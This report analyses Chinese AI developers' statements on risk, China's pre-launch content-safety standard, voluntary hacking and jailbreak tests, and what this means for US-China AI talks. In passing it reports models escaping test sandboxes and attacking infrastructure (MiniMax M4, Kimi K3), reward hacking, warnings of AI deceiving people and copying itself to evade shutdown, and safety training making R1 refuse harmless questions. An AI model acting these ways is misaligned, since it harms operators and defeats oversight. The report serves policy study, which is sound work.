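# Chinese AI companies on AI risk and governance, and how their experience can inform talks between governments

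## The companies, what they know, and the kinds of talks between countries

Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models that rank not far behind the leading American ones, and many of these companies let anyone download their models. By building, testing and running the models, their engineers learn where the models fail, what people try to do with them and which precautions work. Diplomats and scholars who discuss the risks of AI seldom have this first-hand knowledge. It has become more useful to them since late September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to open official talks on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement.

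An AI model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model answers questions, writes software or carries out longer tasks well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose abilities come close to the best that exist at the time, so the standard rises with every strong release. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an app or an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests, with the customer paying by the amount of text. It can also publish the weights. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters others can download, modify and deploy, even when the training data or the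 development process stays private. People often call these models "open source", although strictly speaking that term implies more openness. The largest Chinese open-weight models are easier to download than to run, because they have trillions of parameters and only a cloud company or a well-equipped laboratory can use one at full size.

### The developers

The main Chinese developers are five large technology groups and four younger companies that make little besides AI.

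Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earns most of its money from online retail and cloud computing. It has published the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some closed. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it called the most powerful of the series, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). NDTV reported that Alibaba planned to publish that model's weights as well. Releasing weights for free suits Alibaba's business reasonably well, since some people who adopt Qwen will rent Alibaba's machines to run it.

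ByteDance earns most of its revenue from advertising in its video apps, including Douyin and TikTok. Its chatbot Doubao had 155 million weekly users by mid-2026, the most in China, according to *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The company has published weights for some smaller models and sells access to its strongest ones. It also makes the Seedance video generators. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026), a column by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, ranks them among the best in the world.

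Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and is a large games publisher, makes the Hunyuan models and has published weights for several of them. Baidu, which depends heavily on search advertising, makes Ernie. Its founder argued for closed models for years before the company released weights in 2025. Huawei sells network equipment, phones and chips. It also makes the Pangu models, some of them open-weight, but other developers care more about its Ascend chips, the main domestic substitute for the American chips that Washington restricts. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China.

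DeepSeek is the best known of the younger companies. It grew out of a hedge fund, and its cheap R1 model upset stock markets around the world in January 2025. It publishes the weights of its main models and intends to continue. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and the expectation of state support.

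Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and sells them through subscriptions and an API. It launched its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company charged $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens at launch, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, then Anthropic's top-scoring model, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Z.AI, formerly known in English as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, installs them for Chinese businesses and public bodies, and sells API access and coding subscriptions. MiniMax makes text and video models and earns much of its income from consumer apps, including a companion chatbot popular outside China. Z.AI and MiniMax both publish the weights of their main text models and listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

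Most of these companies have trouble getting Chinese users to pay. Graylin and colleagues found that text models and general assistants bring in little revenue in China, with video generation the exception, and that a growing share of the developers' income comes from abroad. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to care what foreign governments think of their models. This is also a reason to read their public statements about safety with some caution, since they may be meant for foreign customers or regulators.

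The same dependence on foreign users helps explain why Chinese companies release open weights. Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, according to a count from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited by 虎嗅网. DW traces the strategy to American chip restrictions, which pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper, good-enough models that anyone could adopt. Graylin and colleagues judge that commerce drives the openness more than politics. The heads of the AI laboratories told them that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and that Alibaba's decision to keep some models more closed was a business one.

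No single company represents China's AI industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese group is probably smaller now. The Shanghai conference exhibited more than 100 models in 2025 and, according to Graylin and colleagues, far fewer a year later. Even so, a consumer app company, a chip seller and a partly state-owned company will want different things from any rule on AI.

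### The distance to the American frontier

On October 27, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one score. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. By early December, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, while Kimi was twelfth with 47. 祁 observed that no Chinese model remained in the top ten.

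Only days before the new version of the index came out, Kimi trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by just three points on the old one, 55 to 58, and the two were about level in Moonshot's own tests, as Willison reported. In the new version, Artificial Analysis draws 60 percent of the index from tests whose questions or answers are private, and it has added new programming and research tasks that a model has to work through on its own. Either change could have hurt Kimi, since a model may have seen public test questions during training or may be weaker at long tasks, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The gap has widened further since October, from 12 points to 18, because American companies released better models.

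Some recent estimates look too favorable to Chinese models in light of these results. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in early October that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That estimate came before the harder index and the American releases of November.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Seven or eight months is a reasonable working estimate, though it may be a little low after this autumn.

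The gap also varies by field, and this variation matters more for a discussion of risk than the overall score. ABC News reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. So Chinese developers probably encounter the most dangerous abilities some months after their American counterparts and can say less about the latest ones. They know more about what happens after a model's weights are published, since the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models.

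### Three kinds of risk, and what only a developer sees

Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose, as when a criminal has it write software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. An accident is harm that nobody intends. For example, a company asks an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, to tidy up old records, and the agent deletes the live customer database. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer stop or correct it, as when an agent copies itself to a machine its operators cannot reach and keeps running there while they try to shut it down. An accident can closely resemble loss of control, but even an expensive failure is an accident if the operators can switch off the record-tidying agent and restore the database from a backup.

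Outsiders can study all three to some extent, and if a model is open-weight, they can test exactly what the company released. But they cannot get the first-hand experience a company gains from building, testing, releasing and running its own models.

The companies' knowledge starts with internal test results. A developer can test a model before and after training it to refuse harmful requests, and can test versions it later discards. Outsiders usually have access only to the finished product.

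Abuse of a company's own service is also visible mainly to that company. In February 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic reported that teams it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It believed they were trying to train their own models on Claude's answers. 祁 points out that these are Anthropic's own findings and attributions, and that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. Only Anthropic holds the account records, so everyone else has to decide how far to trust its interpretation of them. Chinese developers hold similar records about their own users, but how much they can see depends on their business. ByteDance can monitor Doubao's millions of users for abuse, but Moonshot cannot see how a stranger uses a copy of Kimi on rented machines.

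Near misses are failures that someone catches before they do damage. Suppose an agent finds and uses a password it should not have during a trial, an engineer notices, and the company changes the permissions before launch. Newspapers and regulators would not hear about the incident, but another developer about to launch a similar agent would want to know.

The last kind of knowledge is how much money, time or model ability a developer loses by adopting each safeguard. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Outsiders can test how well the released model hacks, but Moonshot would have to tell them whether the cut also made it worse at ordinary programming. The company could check by comparing versions trained with and without the data, if it kept both. Governments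 would need to know the result before asking every developer to take the same precaution.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. They call official talks Track 1 and give less official talks higher numbers.

| Kind of meeting | Who attends | Whom they speak for | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks (Track 1) | Government delegations | Their states | Commitments, joint statements, permanent channels between governments |
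| Track 1.5 | Officials together with outside experts | Usually themselves, though officials report back | Proposals that officials have heard and can take home; no commitments |
| Track 2 | Scholars, former officials, company staff | Themselves | Joint papers, shared terms, suggested test methods, personal contacts |

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Shortly afterwards, Xu and Sun (2024) argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that unofficial (Track 2) meetings remained useful because participants can discuss sensitive matters more flexibly. They saw a weakness in who attended recent Track 2 meetings on AI, since most participants came from foreign policy or the military and few from industry. Official talks have an advantage that expert meetings lack, at least on the Chinese side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted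 in China Daily, described the official track as a "green light from the top" that lets others start talking.

A Chinese participant in any of these meetings may voice a company's view, a scholar's view or the state's position, and foreign listeners often confuse them. Xu and Sun write as scholars, one at a Washington think tank and the other at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so their claim that industry experts would improve the talks does not show that any company wants to attend. Officials such as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, give the state's position. In September 2026 he warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political and ideological security, and he also named cyberattacks and data leaks, ABC News reported. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The Chinese word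 *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official and an American engineer can agree that it is important but mean different things by it.

Company views are harder to find, and many reach foreigners second-hand. Developers at the Shanghai conference complained to Graylin and colleagues that existing rules were a burden, and several argued that American chip restrictions leave them less computing power for safety tests. The second claim may well be true, but the people making it want the chips. Companies also do not reliably know what the state intends. The laboratory heads who said they faced no pressure to close their models were speaking in the same month that Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that nobody had told the companies yet, that officials disagreed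 among themselves, or that the plan was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, deals with all three groups. It writes risk frameworks with Chinese developers and organizes exchanges between Chinese and foreign experts. Its staff's statements are evidence of informed opinion in Beijing but not, by themselves, of company practice or state policy, because Concordia neither builds frontier models nor represents the government.

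## What Chinese companies say about AI risk

Chinese AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman suggested that Chinese developers could not yet see the risks that American laboratories report. In December, MiniMax announced that its newest model had proved capable of attacking the company's own infrastructure, and DeepSeek published a policy that treats loss of control as a risk the company has to manage.

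Chinese officials and scholars are easier to quote on AI risk than company executives. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, collects statements by Xi Jinping, other officials and several professors, but none by a company executive. Much of what the companies have said publicly is in white papers, papers about their models, and policies, which rarely show who inside the company holds the view.

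### Harmful content and hacking

Chinese companies have to deal with harmful content whether or not it worries them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, sets safety tests for models. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a newsletter issue on Chinese AI, points out that a substantial part of these tests measures agreement with the Communist Party's definition of safety. A company's promise to block harmful content is therefore weak evidence of what its engineers think.

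Some admissions go beyond what a regulator would ask for. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), which compares Chinese and American documents, reports that the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China.

The most recent text on AI and crime with company involvement is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report for governments, companies and researchers. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, along with academics from China and abroad. The report ranks misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because all three already cause harm. The contributors did not speak for their employers, so the report does not establish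 the companies' own views.

Companies that write about hacking often stress how AI helps defenders. Tencent argued in a 2023 white paper that AI can predict attacks by monitoring web traffic for unusual patterns, though it also warned of flaws in the open-source software that developers use to build models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers also promote open weights as useful to defenders, since a security team can inspect, modify and run such a model itself.

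By the end of 2026, two companies were also treating their own models as possible weapons. Moonshot said in October that it had cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. MiniMax then gave an unusually concrete account of its new flagship, M4, which the state-run Global Times reported (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). According to MiniMax, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, and found and patched serious unknown flaws in open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape its sandbox, the closed environment used to test it, and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. The company strengthened its defenses as a result.

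The two companies chose different remedies. Moonshot tried to weaken the ability itself before releasing the model for download. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and plans to provide them to a small group of approved research institutions, all in China.

### Agents and loss of control

DeepSeek has set out the most detailed view of loss of control. Its earlier explanation for users of its models mentions the risks of improper use and describes the company as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence (AGI). The policy it published on December 3, 2026 covers much more. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the policy's opening argument that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause "systemic" consequences. DeepSeek names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological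 risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek thinks these risks depend on a model's tendencies, the resources it can reach and where someone runs it, as well as its abilities. For example, two models may both be able to deceive people when only one tends to do so. A test of ability alone would rate them the same.

DeepSeek has also had to deal with a smaller form of the problem, reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered how DeepSeek reduces it.

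Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese startup StepFun, went further in July 2025 by signing the "Shanghai Consensus" in his own name at a meeting of leading Chinese and foreign scientists. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the statement warns that advanced AI systems may deceive humans and escape their control, and that some existing systems already have the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Zhu was willing to endorse these claims in front of foreign colleagues, but his signature does not show that StepFun trains its models any differently.

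Outside researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment, and they warned that hostile users could take advantage of this because the model is public. Moonshot did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The story also mentions similar incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which those companies had reported themselves. One unanswered request proves little, but it would help other developers who run agents if Moonshot explained how the escape happened.

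Security companies tend to describe AI agents as a business problem. In *末日警告还是恐惧营销？AI安全议题刷屏一周* (吕倩, 2026), Fan Yuan, chairman of the Chinese security firm DAS-Security, said that AI had turned from an assistant that answers questions into a digital employee that does work. A mistake that once produced wrong information can now stop a business or destroy assets. Fan also agreed with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that these risks create a market. His view is unsurprising, since his company sells protection against them.

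The World Internet Conference report is more cautious than DeepSeek or Zhu. It lists loss of control and self-replication as catastrophic risks, but says too little is known about what would trigger them. It still recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut a system down.

### Jobs and the fear of falling behind

DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli has spoken about job loss, which is not one of the company's four risks. According to Reuters, he told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He wanted technology companies to act as defenders of society when that happened. The conference's report a year later places employment among the risks whose effects are building up gradually.

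Others in the industry worry more about losing ground to the United States. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the clearest statement of this kind to reporters in September 2026 at Huawei Connect, the company's conference in Shanghai. According to *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan 2026), Xu reasoned that American developers have far more computing power, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. They may therefore perceive risks that Chinese developers can't. Xu concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel these risks too, though he also wanted to balance development with managing risk.

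The first part of this argument has support outside Huawei. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow. A Chinese developer could learn about a danger from an American test report, or from an exchange between engineers, without building a model that poses it. MiniMax's report on M4 also suggests that at least one Chinese company was seeing serious cyber risks less than three months after Xu spoke.

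Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the Chinese venture capital firm Source Code Capital, took nearly the opposite view that same month. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he called for more effort on testing whether models are reliable and secure than on extending what they can do. Zhang is an investor and Xu runs a company that sells AI chips, so neither speaks for the model developers.

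The developers' staff complain mostly about computing power. Journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026 and found that basically every researcher they spoke to was short of it, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that someone at DeepSeek compared a monopoly on AI to Hitler with an atomic bomb. The comparison appeared on September 17, five days after the head of Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down. Anyone who sees a monopoly as that dangerous will probably not want to slow down while a rival is ahead.

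### What Chinese and American documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked systematically for AI risks that both China and the United States recognize. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They took the government texts from an international policy database and a Concordia AI report, and chose company documents that gave details about safety. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later, but the team found few from Chinese companies, so it went back as far as 2021 for those. It left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

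Researchers who read both languages went through the originals line by line and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. They used categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents run from Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

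| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Weak performance in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
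| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Chinese and American documents differ greatly on some dangerous abilities, despite the moderate rating for the category. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical weapons, but a safety benchmark from CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, next to gambling and pornography. That approach checks whether a model produces forbidden text. The test in the American documents was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. The Chinese documents also showed little concern about persuasion by AI, and much less concern than the American ones about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

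DeepSeek's new policy includes both manipulation and loss of control, so the study probably understates how much leading companies in the two countries now agree. The study is also out of date on the American side, because many of its American passages come from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has rescinded.

A further problem is that the Chinese and American documents come from different kinds of authors. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The federal executive branch wrote most of the other American passages. On many topics, the study therefore compares Chinese companies with the American government, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the country or the kind of author. The researchers also did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so another team might have rated some topics differently.

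Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how people carry out a policy. In a 2023 white paper, for example, Alibaba recommended a "multidimensional security evaluation" before anyone uses a model. That recommendation does not show whether Alibaba evaluated a particular Qwen model, how hard the tests were or what happened if the model failed.

### What the companies want from governments

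Several companies want to stay free to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's policy keeps its commitment to open weights because, as 刘 reports, the company believes they help research and the economy, make AI more transparent and strengthen society's defenses. Z.AI made a similar argument in the paper on its early GLM-130B model, recommending wide rather than restricted access to language models as a defense against harm. DeepSeek now accepts that it loses much of its control over how people use a model once they have the weights. An internal ethics committee has to approve the release of the company's more capable models.

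Companies may not want open models to be completely exempt from the rules. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, DeepSeek and Alibaba call in a paper for independent verification and more transparency from leading developers. The paper also says that careless exemptions for open-source AI could create risks. It describes the scope of China's rules as unclear, because they apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and small research teams may not know whether this includes them. The summary is only a rough guide to the two companies' position, since it is second-hand and MEXC has no special knowledge of AI policy.

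A shared set of tests would suit companies that sell abroad, because they could avoid proving the same thing to each government separately. Alibaba's white paper suggested that a provider that cannot test its own model could hire a neutral third party, which is a weaker request than the later paper's call for independent verification. The World Internet Conference report goes further than both, proposing that countries share incident reports and coordinate their evaluations so that results are comparable. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

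The companies also have practical reasons to fear that safety rules will become trade barriers. American chip controls already limit their computing power, and restrictions on the models themselves could follow. Lawfare argues against an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because they have helped in emergencies. One company used an open-weight model on its own machines to investigate a cyberattack, finishing in hours instead of the usual days without sending sensitive data outside the company. The Chinese government could also create barriers. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI technologies, although Concordia AI judged that they would not end the release of open-weight models.

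Chinese state media describe American safety warnings as a trade weapon. In September 2026, analysts in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* dismissed the calls as an attempt to keep control of the market. Some Chinese executives may well agree, but the article is better evidence of how state media want readers to see the dispute than of what companies believe.

### Conviction or positioning

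A company may warn about a risk because its staff believe the risk is real, or because regulators and foreign customers expect the warning. A company can have both motives, and readers can rarely tell them apart from the wording. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in July 2026, almost five months before DeepSeek included that risk in its policy. DeepSeek's list also closely matches the risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the term EU law uses. The policy would therefore look familiar to officials in Beijing and Brussels whether or not DeepSeek's engineers believe in the risks it lists.

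Xu's remarks were just as convenient. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) described the official position on September 14, three days before news of Xu's call for Chinese developers to speed up. Faster development would also need more chips, which Huawei sells. Xu may be sincere, but he would have had political and commercial reasons to say the same thing even if he were not.

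Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than statements. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of one of its models. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. A company interested only in its reputation would probably not have given up control of the findings before knowing them, unless it was confident of doing well.

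MiniMax's disclosure is harder to interpret. Revealing that its own model could attack the company's systems is embarrassing, and withholding abilities probably loses it some customers. But the same announcement advertises a very powerful model. Offering the restricted abilities only to Chinese institutions may reflect concern about misuse, a wish to please the government, or both.

There is even less evidence of how ByteDance views AI risk. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new unit that finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. Some of that work can make a model safer, but a company that cared only about performance would need all of it. The unit's place at the top level of the company, alongside Douyin, is therefore only weak evidence that safety matters there.

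Better evidence of conviction would come from cases in which safety conflicts with a company's self-interest. A company could delay a profitable model without a government order, or report a dangerous failure before outsiders discovered it. It could also publish how many people and how much computing power it assigns to safety tests, and whether those resources shrink when a competitor pulls ahead. DeepSeek could face such a conflict under its own policy, which commits it to releasing the weights of a future model that matches the best closed ones in a dangerous field only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. So far DeepSeek has given the strongest sign of conviction, while positioning explains the public records of Huawei and ByteDance at least as well as conviction does.

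## How companies assess the risks of their own models

Chinese companies must test a chatbot for forbidden content before offering it to the public, and the pass marks are published. Companies largely decide for themselves whether to test a model for risks from hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. DeepSeek's promise to assess its strongest models before releasing their weights therefore depends mostly on tests that DeepSeek chooses.

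### The safety assessment before launch

The legal duty to assess models comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued in 2023. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that providers of these services must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. They must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, deals fairly in business and is adequately transparent and reliable.

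Those aims are broad, and companies need figures to test against. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on November 1, 2025, provides them. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to the registration process, so a company that used a different method would probably have to persuade the regulator that its method was as good.

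The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information and finance.

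| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

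The company first writes a bank of test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other risks, and must update it every month. It then puts randomly drawn questions to the model. Human reviewers check one set of answers, and keyword filters or classification models (programs trained to sort text into categories) check another. At least 90 percent of the answers in each set must pass.

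The third test in the table prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The test has to include questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms, which is harder than training it to refuse.

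The standard's pass mark is 90 percent, so a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. This mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. The live service also has to screen what users type and act against those who keep entering forbidden material, for example by suspending them. Users should therefore see fewer bad answers than the test result suggests.

The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. If a company uses the smallest allowed bank and sample, a risk with 20 questions in the bank contributes only about ten to the sample. The model could reveal trade secrets in all ten answers and still pass easily.

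The company also has to check its training data. Before collecting from a source, it takes a sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of such content. These checks probably affect political content more than material that teaches dangerous skills, because a textbook on microbiology or network security contains nothing illegal.

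Companies can do all this testing themselves or hire an outside firm, and the CAC decides whether to accept the result. Its officials also question models directly. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects.

After an important update, the company must reassess the model in-house. The Georgetown University editors of the standard's English translation doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

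### Tests that companies choose to run

A developer learns little from the legal test about how its model compares with others or how well it withstands determined attacks. DeepSeek examined both questions in a safety report on R1, its reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The report accompanied the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. The January preprint that made R1 famous contained no comparable safety evaluation.

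DeepSeek's researchers ran R1 and several competing models on public safety benchmarks and on the company's own questions. They repeated the tests in dozens of languages and tried jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They also tested R1 with and without a risk control system, in which a second model reviews an exchange and can block the answer.

Without that system, DeepSeek judged R1's safety to be moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the system, it rated R1's safety as superior. The company also admitted that a jailbroken R1 could produce more workable plans for tasks such as making explosives, because it reasons better than its predecessors. It warned that outsiders could weaken a public model's protections by training it further.

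The report was fairly candid, but its comparison with GPT-4o shows only that R1 was about as safe as a well-known competitor, which may not have been safe enough. The better result also applies only to DeepSeek's own service, which includes the risk control system. People who download R1 don't get that system and have to add their own filter.

The January preprint contained one useful figure on how much a safeguard reduced performance. Safety training had made R1 refuse some harmless questions in Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. R1 answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek wrote that the model would have scored above 70 percent without the safety training.

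DeepSeek mainly tested answers, but a reasoning model also writes out its intermediate steps. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined those steps in R1 and found sensitive content in 6 percent of them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. They called this a new type of content risk. Companies that show the reasoning to users would miss this content if they filtered only the final answer.

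In 2026 some companies began to report tests of hacking ability. On August 14, Z.AI warned that its new GLM-5.3 was very capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model* (2026). The company worked with vetted security partners during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

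Published benchmark scores help because other people can run the same test and check the result. CyberGym, for example, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. But the score depends on the set-up as well as the model. An agent with good tools, plenty of time and ten attempts at each flaw will do better than the same agent with one attempt, and a determined criminal would allow it many. A company that tests with a weak set-up can therefore honestly report a low score for a dangerous model.

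The companies also report different kinds of evidence. Z.AI gave benchmark scores, MiniMax described what M4 did in particular trials, and Moonshot highlighted a remedy, the removal of hacking data. Readers can't use these statements to rank the three models by danger. *10 key insights*, Concordia AI's introduction to its service for monitoring severe AI risks, says that developers' self-assessments lack standardization and independent verification. The 2026 announcements support the criticism about standardization.

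Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves to other machines (self-replication), without disclosing the results. The company may have good reasons, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a server could help attackers. But it could still publish the type of test and the overall result, which outsiders need in order to tell whether the findings are reassuring or alarming.

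### Why passing a content test says little about severe harm

Suppose a company samples 1,000 answers at random and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of getting 1,000 answers without a failure is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003, or 0.3 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, because any higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5 percent of the time. When a sample has no failures, dividing three by the number of answers gives a quick estimate of the bound.

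A service that handles ten million queries a day could therefore still fail up to 30,000 times a day, though the real number may be far lower. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the company would need about 30 million clean answers in a row, far more than human reviewers could read before each launch.

The calculation is also reliable only if the test questions resemble what people ask the live service, and they usually don't. Most users want help with things like homework or an email, so a test full of provocative questions probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use. But it may understate the rate for someone who keeps rewording a dangerous request until the model answers it.

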